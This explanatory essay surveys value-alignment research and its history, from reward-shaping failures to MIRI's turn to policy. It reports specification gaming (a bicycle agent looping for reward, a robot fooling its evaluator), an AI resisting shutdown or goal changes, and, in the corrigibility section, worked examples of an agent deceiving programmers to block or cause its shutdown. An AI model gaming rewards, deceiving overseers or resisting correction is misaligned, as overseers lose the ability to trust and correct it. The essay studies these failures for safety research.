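# Who works on value alignment in AI, and what their research programmes aim to achieve

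## What is value alignment, and who counts as working on it?

Value alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system's goals and behaviour fit what people want and value. It arises because engineers seldom write out, step by step, what a modern AI system should do. They give the system examples to learn from or a score to maximise, and learn afterwards whether the examples or the score captured what they meant. Researchers in universities, companies and non-profit institutes work on the problem. Some fear that people could lose control of far more capable AI, while others study the damage that existing systems do, for instance in hiring and in the courts.

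### A bicycle that rode in circles

A small, often retold failure shows how a program's score can diverge from what its designers intended. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to teach a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used machine learning, in which a program improves through data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, the textbook kind, the program gives an answer to an example, such as the name of the animal in a photograph, and the training procedure adjusts the program towards the right answer. Randløv and Alstrøm used reinforcement learning, in which nobody supplies right answers. The program, called an agent, takes actions that change its situation, and it occasionally receives a number called the reward.

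The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. It scores the agent's behaviour and so defines what the agent is trained to do. R(s, a, s′) is the reward when an agent in state s takes action a and lands in state s′. The aim of training is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that makes the expected total R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … as large as possible. The designer's purpose enters this sum only through the rewards. The factor γ is at most 1, and the designer can set it lower to make later rewards count for less.

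Paying the agent only on arrival would be the honest way to score a bicycle ride, but a beginner falls over long before it arrives anywhere. In the first 151 trials of one run the longest ride was 7 metres. So Randløv and Alstrøm added points for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. They paid the agent for riding towards the goal and charged it nothing for riding away. The bicycle then went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres about its starting point, according to the passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Half of every circle led towards the goal and earned points, and the other half was free. (Some retellings, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) among them, have the bicycle circling the goal instead.)

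Klassen gives a simplified version with numbers. Each step along a short road loses the rider 1 point, and arriving earns 100. To help, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so a rider who goes forward and back gains a point, ends up in the same place and can repeat the loop. Arriving earns 100 points only once and ends the ride. If later points count as much as early ones, the rider therefore scores most by repeating the loop forever and never arriving.

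The fix is to subtract 3 points for each step back, so that the round trip loses 2. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) generalises this fix. Each state s is given a potential Φ(s), such as a measure of how near it is to the goal, and each move from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. This addition shifts the long-run value of every action available in s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

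That theorem guarantees that the helper points will not corrupt the original reward, but not that the original reward expressed what the designer wanted. For example, a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter can do very well by pushing things under the table. The example comes from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their makers, 16 of them told for the first time by the scientists involved. Researchers call the harmful surprises specification gaming, meaning that the agent exploits the letter of its reward against the intent behind it. Dharna and colleagues argue that today's large models, trained on internet-scale data and then refined with reinforcement learning, still have the problem and can make it worse. A collection of striking accounts cannot establish how often such failures happen, but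 it does show that they have occurred across many branches of machine learning and in experts' work.

### Aligned with whom?

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) introduced general readers to this problem and to the people trying to solve it. In the introduction, which the study guide SuperSummary quotes, he defines the problem broadly. A model should "capture our norms and values", grasp people's meaning and intentions and, most importantly, act as they wish. In the bicycle example these requirements coincide, because the people who wrote the reward were the only ones with a stake in the ride. The program did not do what they wanted.

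Many researchers separate value alignment from a narrower aim, intent alignment, because what a system's operator wants may not be good for other people. An intent-aligned system tries to do what its operator wants either way.

Phone notifications are a fair test case. In the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian described how social media companies such as Facebook had once used supervised learning to predict which notification a user was most likely to tap, and sent that one. This wore users out, and they switched notifications off or left. The companies then moved to reinforcement learning, which can take long-term effects into account. For example, the system earns no more reward if the sixth notification from now makes the user switch them all off. Christian noted that Facebook's system had the same architecture that the AI company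 DeepMind had used to play Atari games, with users in place of the game.

Suppose such a system works exactly as the company hopes and learns to interrupt people as often as they will tolerate. It is intent-aligned, because it does what its operator wanted. Whether it is value-aligned depends on whether the interruptions leave users better off, which the reward function doesn't measure. Christian offered no evidence that users are worse off, but the example only requires that they could be, and a reward with no term for their good does not rule that out.

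It can also be unclear who the "operator" is. In much of the theoretical literature, Christian observed, a human H builds a robot R, and the question is whether R will faithfully do what H has in mind. He thought this a hobbyist's picture. People who used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, reached it over the internet, could not retrain it at will and could lose access whenever the company chose. The operator of such a model could be the company or the person typing. When the model refuses a dangerous request, it frustrates the user but may be doing just what the company intended. Aiming for value alignment does not make this easier, because researchers must then decide whose values count, and philosophers disagree about that too.

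Some writers define the problem more narrowly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, opening a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, limits himself to the version that concerns "full-blown superintelligences", meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work. By that definition, the bicycle and the notifications are not instances of the problem, though they may illustrate it well.

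Each of these definitions counts a different set of people as working on alignment. A researcher who checks whether a risk score treats Black and White defendants differently works on alignment if the term means value alignment. If it means intent alignment, she may not, since the court that bought the score could be content with it. On Carlsmith's usage, she works in another field.

### The two alarms

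Christian took the wide view before he had done most of his research. He committed to the book full-time in the second half of 2016. By then, he told Wiblin and Harris, two earlier books had each raised an alarm. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned of long-run existential risk from AI, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* raised concerns about the ethics of data-driven systems already in use. Christian thought the two groups of readers were "really colliding" and had begun to share a research agenda. He wanted to write about the people who responded to these warnings.

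The label "first responders" fits Christian's image of a fire alarm, but it comes from the sentence "we meet the alignment problem's 'first-responders'" on the back cover of the 2021 Norton edition of his book *The alignment problem*. Christian's website carries the same text. It is promotional copy, and no group of researchers adopted the label as a name. The fire alarm is a better guide to whom Christian had in mind, because he used that image himself in the interview.

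Brian Christian interviewed about 100 people for his research, which he told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, took four years. He shared with many of them his hunch that technical work on AI safety and work on fairness, accountability and transparency were one project. He reasoned that in both cases people want machine learning systems to do what we want, whether the system is a parole tool with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion. About half agreed and half disagreed. Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, was among those who agreed early. He told Christian that the two sets of problems were closely related even at a technical level and that people underrated this.

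The fraction is a rough estimate. Christian gave it from memory and did not say how the halves divided between the two groups. He also chose whom to interview, and said he was not much inclined to talk to people who thought human-level AI was a century away. His remark that more people had since come round to his view than had left it is also an impression, and he had a stake in being right. Still, he said the idea was "pretty polarising" when he began, and he had little reason to exaggerate resistance to his own thesis.

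The first third of Christian's book covers bias in hiring, stereotypes in language models and errors in medicine. He explained that he put this material first partly as an "on-ramp" for readers who had never thought seriously about safety, so that they could go on to imagine "that sort of thing but worse". This order unites the two subjects in one story, but a reader concerned mainly with people wrongly refused parole might object that her subject matters in its own right, not just as an introduction to safety.

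### Two communities and the people in both

The groups that Christian brought together have become recognisable communities. The safety community consists of researchers who mainly work on loss of control and other large-scale failures of advanced AI. They worry above all about long-run risk, the possibility that much more capable AI causes catastrophe, including human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The ethics community consists of researchers who mainly work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of deployed systems. They concentrate on near-term harms, which AI systems already cause or will soon cause, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans, leaks of private data, and the use of artists' work for training without consent.

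Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, make the most direct case for treating all this as one field. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition but still talk as if bias, misinformation and privacy were at the edge of the subject or outside it. They distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that governs how they classify actual cases, and find that the two differ in AI safety. They want researchers to classify work by the definition they would accept, partly because a field's boundaries affect who collaborates with whom and which experts politicians hear.

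This argument is about where the boundary should be, and it presupposes that researchers often draw it elsewhere. Preventing harm is also different from alignment, even on the wide definition. A terrorist can do harm with a model that tries to do exactly what its operator wants. The essay *alignment is not all you need* adds that companies racing to be first might never properly apply a solution to the alignment problem, even if someone had found one. People who work on misuse or on competition between companies are reducing harm from AI, but it is less clear whether they work on value alignment, and usage varies.

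The wide definition still seems right for the core of both communities, because the same difficulty recurs in both. A company that trains a filter on its past hiring decisions is asking for more decisions like those, and it gets them, along with their prejudices. This is close to what happened with the bicycle, with one large difference. The people who scored the bicycle could see at once that it was going in circles and had good reason to stop it, whereas the people the filter rejects did not write the score and may never learn that it exists. The ethics community therefore has to ask about power and redress as well as measurement, and a technical fix like the one Ng, Harada and Russell found will often be the smaller part of the work.

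Different groups of researchers share some of the technical problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that researchers study what a network computes internally because watching its behaviour may not be enough. One reason for this worry is that a capable system might deceive people, and another is that some kinds of discrimination depend on how an algorithm reaches its answer, not only on what the answer is. Specification gaming is also a shared problem. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* called it "very relevant and urgent", and gave the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

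People often belong to both communities. By 2021 Christian was seeing more papers with authors from both, though he gave no count.

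## How did value alignment become a research field?

In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, told a scientific meeting in Chicago that a machine can do more than its makers put into it. He cited a checkers program that reviewed its past games and changed the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was clearly better than the person who had programmed it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, concluded that such programs were already not fully under their makers' control.

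Wiener thought that being able to switch a machine off is not enough if it works too fast for people to know when they should. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that had learned from war games to fight a nuclear war could win on points at the cost of national survival. If people cannot step in once the machine has started, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Randløv and Alstrøm also gave their circling bicycle the wrong purpose, but they could watch it and try again, which would not be possible in the cases that worried Wiener.

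In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

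Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. His argument gives a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but no reason to expect the improvements to be large. If each gain were smaller than the one before, progress could level off. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has also objected that slightly worse versions of a new technology usually come first, especially when many people are trying to build it. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, accept much of this but think the danger remains, because people could also lose control of AI that improves gradually.

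Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he also saw that the machine's aims could be a problem. In a 1959 paper that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he had also rejected cutting the power as a solution, reasoning that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

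### An institute founded to build the machine

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now claims to have been the first organisation to work on value alignment, but its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", according to the history on its website. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "Singularity" meant the point at which technological progress becomes too fast to follow. The institute took its current name in 2013.

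In its early tax filings, the institute described its mission differently, as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The two descriptions are compatible. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) was already asking how to design a benevolent machine, but he treated this as part of building one and not as a reason to wait.

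In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that until late 2002 he had assumed that if humanity survived long enough to build one, a superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he noticed that making it friendly would take work, he had not really believed that he could fail. Then he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have been disastrous. He now thought that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe.

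Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on that essay. He thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the cautious group would probably not be first. Another reader answered that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Legg was at least right that the design matters. Burden and colleagues describe safety work before 2014 as largely theoretical. They say that deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks), which took off in 2012, showed researchers what advanced AI might look like and so prompted more experiments.

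The institute's early influence came more from the audience it gathered than from its research. It helped found an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning and AI grew into LessWrong, an online forum where many future alignment researchers first learned about the subject. Most of the institute's mathematical research on alignment came after 2013.

### Oxford and *Superintelligence*

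In 2005 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. It studied threats to human survival, including advanced AI, and gave the subject a base in academia. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it attributed the closure to growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

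The subject had lacked respectability. The astronomer Martin Rees took other threats to humanity seriously, but in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* he placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, two prominent writers on the singularity, at or beyond "the visionary fringe". He compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. He nevertheless co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, where AI is one of the main subjects of research.

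Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the existing arguments together in one book. His best-known example is a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it resists anyone who interferes because that would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not obviously help. The system can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting, using as much of the planet's resources as it can get.

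The argument behind the example has two main parts. The first, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If it is true, intelligence alone will not make a machine benevolent, contrary to what the young Yudkowsky had expected. The second part, instrumental convergence, develops an idea of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A system will usually do better at achieving its goal, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running, acquires resources and prevents people from changing the goal. A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would therefore tend to be dangerous even if the goal sounded harmless.

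Ben Garfinkel, a later critic of this argument, pointed out that even if most possible designs have a dangerous property, engineers may choose one that does not. Most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave some of them open, yet airliners fly with all of them shut because their designers have good reason to want that. How reassuring this is depends on whether AI developers would notice dangerous tendencies in weaker systems first and know how to remove them. The argument he criticised therefore does not establish that a catastrophe is likely by default, but I. J. Good's question of what aims to give the machines had become hard to dismiss.

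Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised *Superintelligence*, and the press covered it widely. Burden and colleagues say this publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed. Their caution is reasonable because deep learning was producing impressive results in the same years and would have drawn attention to AI's risks anyway.

### Where the words came from

In 2013 the problem still had no settled name. Yudkowsky's circle called it the "friendly AI problem" and others called it the "control problem". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed the name "value alignment" in 2014. In an Edge.org discussion that November, he argued that the field should pursue intelligence aligned with human values instead of intelligence alone. He wanted value alignment to be an intrinsic part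 of mainstream AI research.

In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares write that their 2014 paper on corrigibility introduced the term "AI alignment problem". Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. MIRI announced the paper in *New paper* on 18 October 2014, a few weeks before Russell contributed to the discussion at Edge.

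Both claims can be true, because the phrases differ. *AI alignment*, a reference entry on LessWrong, credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem" for the main subproblem of matching an AI's preferences to human preferences. It uses "AI alignment" for the whole subject, including forecasts of how fast AI might gain abilities. The corrigibility paper's authors made the claim about it themselves, a decade later, and the similar dates don't show who first used the word "alignment" in conversation. The MIRI authors had a reason to prefer "alignment" to "control", which to them suggested building an AI that wants bad things and then forcing it to behave. They hoped to build one that wanted the right things from the start.

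### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Volunteers still ran it when it held its first conference, which brought about 80 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for the conference. The organisers kept the press out and barred participants from repeating anyone's remarks without permission, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

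The scientific committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Francesca Rossi, president of the main international AI conference organisation. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also took part, along with several people who would soon shape alignment research in companies and universities, including Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Viktoriya Krakovna and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI that December.

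The programme opened with overview talks on law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI and AI's long-term future, the last given by Russell. That afternoon Andrew McAfee, James Manyika and Michael Osborne spoke on AI's effects on the economy, and the next morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others discussed when human-level AI might arrive. The session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came only on the second afternoon. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke, and Yudkowsky and Legg sat on the panel with Vinge. The last morning covered law, including liability for self-driving cars and the use of autonomous weapons. The published programme does not mention discrimination by algorithms, which researchers elsewhere were already studying.

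FLI published an open letter on 11 January calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and the founders of DeepMind. Three days later, a University of Washington notice about two of its own signatories (2015) reported hundreds of signatories. The physicist Stephen Hawking also signed, and newspapers around the world covered the letter, usually naming him or Musk near the top.

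A signature did not commit anyone to Bostrom's views. The letter mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction, and researchers who thought both far-fetched could sign it with a clear conscience. The accompanying document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, was more specific. It began with jobs, law and weapons and then divided the technical work into four parts:

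- verification, or whether engineers built the system correctly
- validity, or whether they built the right system, given that one can meet its specification and still do harm
- security against attackers
- control, or whether people can still fix a system after they have got it wrong

Russell and his co-authors also recommended longer-term research on superintelligence and intelligence explosions, citing MIRI's work. But a specialist in software verification could contribute to the programme without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

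Within weeks, Musk gave FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). That July, FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. Musk's gift and $1.2 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded the programme. Several teams, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, studied how a system could learn people's preferences by watching them. Others worked on AI that explains its decisions, human control of autonomous weapons, and AI's effects on the economy. MIRI received a grant for its mathematical research, and the largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy and policy.

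All this made it easier for machine-learning researchers to take an interest. Worry about AI no longer came only from philosophers and an institute outside the universities, since leaders of the profession had publicly endorsed it. Academics could now apply for grants to study the subject, publish in the usual places and point to a list of technical problems when colleagues were sceptical. The 2009 edition of the standard textbook had mentioned existential risk as something that certain writers discussed, but the 2020 edition presented alignment in the introduction and in the authors' own voice, according to a 2020 forum post comparing the editions. Russell is one of those authors, though, so this is weaker evidence of a general change of mind than it looks.

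### The sceptics

In March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known reply to the alarm. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that the problem might arise one day, but saw no productive way to work on it so early.

Russell argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that Ng's comparison was wrong, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily to build more capable AI. A fairer comparison, he thought, would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. This answers Ng's point that the problem is distant, but not his point about whether early work would be useful. Such work could still be wasted if it assumed the wrong kind of machine.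 The Puerto Rico priorities were a better answer to that objection, because much of the research they listed would be useful for existing systems too.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked AAAI's fellows, a group of eminent AI researchers, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, about two thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni concluded that experts did not consider it a threat. That November, Allan Dafoe and Russell objected that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected it in 30 years could well have wanted research to start at once.

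### Who was working on it at the end of 2016

By the end of 2016, several universities had groups whose main subject was the long-term risks of AI. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute. Cambridge had CSER and, from October, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which also studied AI's nearer-term effects. Russell had opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August. FLI mainly gave grants and organised meetings.

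In 2016, DeepMind and OpenAI each employed a few safety researchers. That June, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated some alignment problems as experiments that machine-learning labs could run. Researchers on fairness and accountability had held separate workshops since 2014, and few people attended both those and the meetings on AI safety.

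## What did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute try to prove, and why did it turn to politics?

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, the attempt to understand idealised reasoning agents mathematically before anyone builds a powerful one. Nobody knew how a superintelligence would work inside, so MIRI's researchers studied what any very capable agent would have to do, such as make decisions and reason about itself. Soares and Fallenstein set out the programme in 2014 in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to build an agent that helps people correct it, since designers will make mistakes.

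MIRI wanted to clear up confusion about words such as "optimisation" and "alignment", and did not expect the answers to be a blueprint. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called this aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when one subtracts infinity from infinity, while a student today can learn concepts that clear the matter up.

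### The shutdown problem

The clearest example of this work is the corrigibility paper that MIRI announced in October 2014. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) that would make the agent:

- shut down when somebody presses the button
- have no incentive to prevent a press
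- have no incentive to cause a press
- build other agents only if they obey the button too
- otherwise get on with its normal task

In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's utility is U_N, the programmers' first attempt at describing the normal task. If they do, its utility is U_S, which is high if the agent shuts down and low if it carries on. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

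After a press this works, because shutting down then scores best. The trouble is the first action, when the agent can still influence which function will apply. Suppose that the normal task is worth 10 points and that the programmers are as likely as not to press the button. By deceiving them, the agent can lower the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%. Either deception takes 1 point off the value of the normal task. The agent's expected utility then depends on how many points it gets for shutting down:

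| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The agent gains by blocking the button press if shutting down is worth too little, and by causing a press if it is worth too much. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something harmful so that the programmers would press it. The agent leaves the programmers alone only when the two outcomes are worth nearly the same, which here requires shutting down to be worth between 7.75 and 10.25 points. The fewer points the agent loses by deceiving them, the narrower this range becomes.

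Choosing the right number once is not enough. An agent that wins a lottery can suddenly achieve more by carrying on, and so has a new reason to avoid shutdown. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the paper's authors, had devised a correction that adjusts itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's utility after a press is U_S + f(a₁), where a₁ is its first action and

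f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁].

E[U_N | no press, a₁] is the utility the agent expects from its normal task if it takes action a₁ and nobody presses the button. The correction adds this amount and subtracts the utility the agent expected from U_S. This makes its expected utility the same with or without a press, so it will not give up even a little utility to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down after a press, because f depends only on the first action and cannot affect the choice of the second.

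The correction does not guarantee that the agent meets the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and it can save 1 point of effort by leaving out the stop command. If somebody then presses the button, the machinery keeps moving, which lowers U_S by a million points. But f rises by a million points to compensate, and by 1 more because the normal task is going slightly better. The agent's total score is therefore 1 point higher without the stop command, so it leaves the command out.

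It also gives the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands on heads and nothing if it lands on tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent the same 10 when the arm pressed the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely. On a larger scale, an agent might commit itself to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

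Soares and colleagues argued that penalising the agent for deceiving people or disabling the button would not be enough, because it would still gain by misleading its programmers and would search for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" had missed. They also thought it was not enough to make the agent unsure of its goal. An agent meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and find out, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

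Soares and colleagues proved that particular constructions fail. They suspected, but did not prove, that no simple combination of the two functions would meet all five requirements. They also left open how to define "shut down", which is difficult because halting heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby. The result does not apply directly to today's language models, whose developers do not write out a utility function for them to maximise, and Soares and colleagues expected the eventual theory of corrigibility to look nothing like theirs. The paper is most useful as a warning that "let people switch it off" is much harder to specify than it sounds.

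### Mathematical guesses and agents inside the world

Another part of the programme dealt with uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and so would be certain of the trillionth digit of pi. A real reasoner that has not had time to calculate it should give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a method called logical induction for assigning such probabilities. It treats them as prices in a market where computer programs bet on mathematical statements, and sets the prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

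The prices eventually become consistent with one another, and they often reflect a pattern long before anyone proves it. But the method is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no indication of how long that is. Soares accepted that machine-learning researchers had no use for it. He valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, but he called it only a hint about how such reasoning works.

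Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. A chess program is outside the game it reasons about, so nothing on the board can damage it, and it doesn't have to model itself as one of the pieces. A robot, by contrast, has to model a world larger than itself and predict a future that depends on its own decisions. Its parts may also work against each other. Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski described these difficulties in 2018 but did not solve them.

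MIRI's researchers found some partial tools, and its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) singled out two. Neither is a method an engineer could use to align a system. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the line between agent and environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation, instead of taking it for granted. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider.

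### Research behind closed doors

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside agent foundations. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a procedure that makes many small adjustments to reduce error, and the resulting networks are hard to understand. Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein hoped to find a different basis for AI that would be transparent and easier to align from the start.

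In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He worried that an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares expected substantial drawbacks, because secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, get scientific feedback and show donors that the work deserved support.

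Two years later, in December 2020, MIRI published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether it had failed because of the way they had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Outsiders cannot settle the question because they never saw most of the research. Soares was referring only to the work begun in 2017, and MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale.

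### From proofs to treaties

MIRI changed course in 2023 after two years of looking for a better plan. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), explained that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median estimate put artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) nine years away. They thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

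Meanwhile the public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader opened by asking guests how likely AI was to lead to doomsday. Bourgon still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan he knew of was less likely to succeed.

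MIRI turned to politics because of a judgement about time and governments, not because it had proved alignment impossible. Someone could accept all its theorems and still reject that judgement. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement. She thought MIRI was better suited to research, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

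In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024) wrote that MIRI's new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) referred to stopping "for a very long time". By December, according to a member of its communications team, MIRI had a new technical governance team and was doing much less alignment research than before.

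Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They want an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence and keep advanced AI chips where inspectors can monitor them. They suggest a very low limit, making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They also want governments to be willing to destroy a data centre that breaks the ban.

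### Can people practise on weaker systems?

Three years earlier, in June 2022, Yudkowsky had argued in his essay *AGI Ruin* that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because the first failure of a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone. Paul Christiano replied that month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the best-known disagreement with Yudkowsky from inside the safety community. He agreed that AI could permanently take control from humanity, possibly soon, and that the first critical try has to succeed, but he argued that people can learn from experiments and failures before then. He expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they could overpower everyone, and he thought people could often check that an idea was good even if they would not have come up with it.

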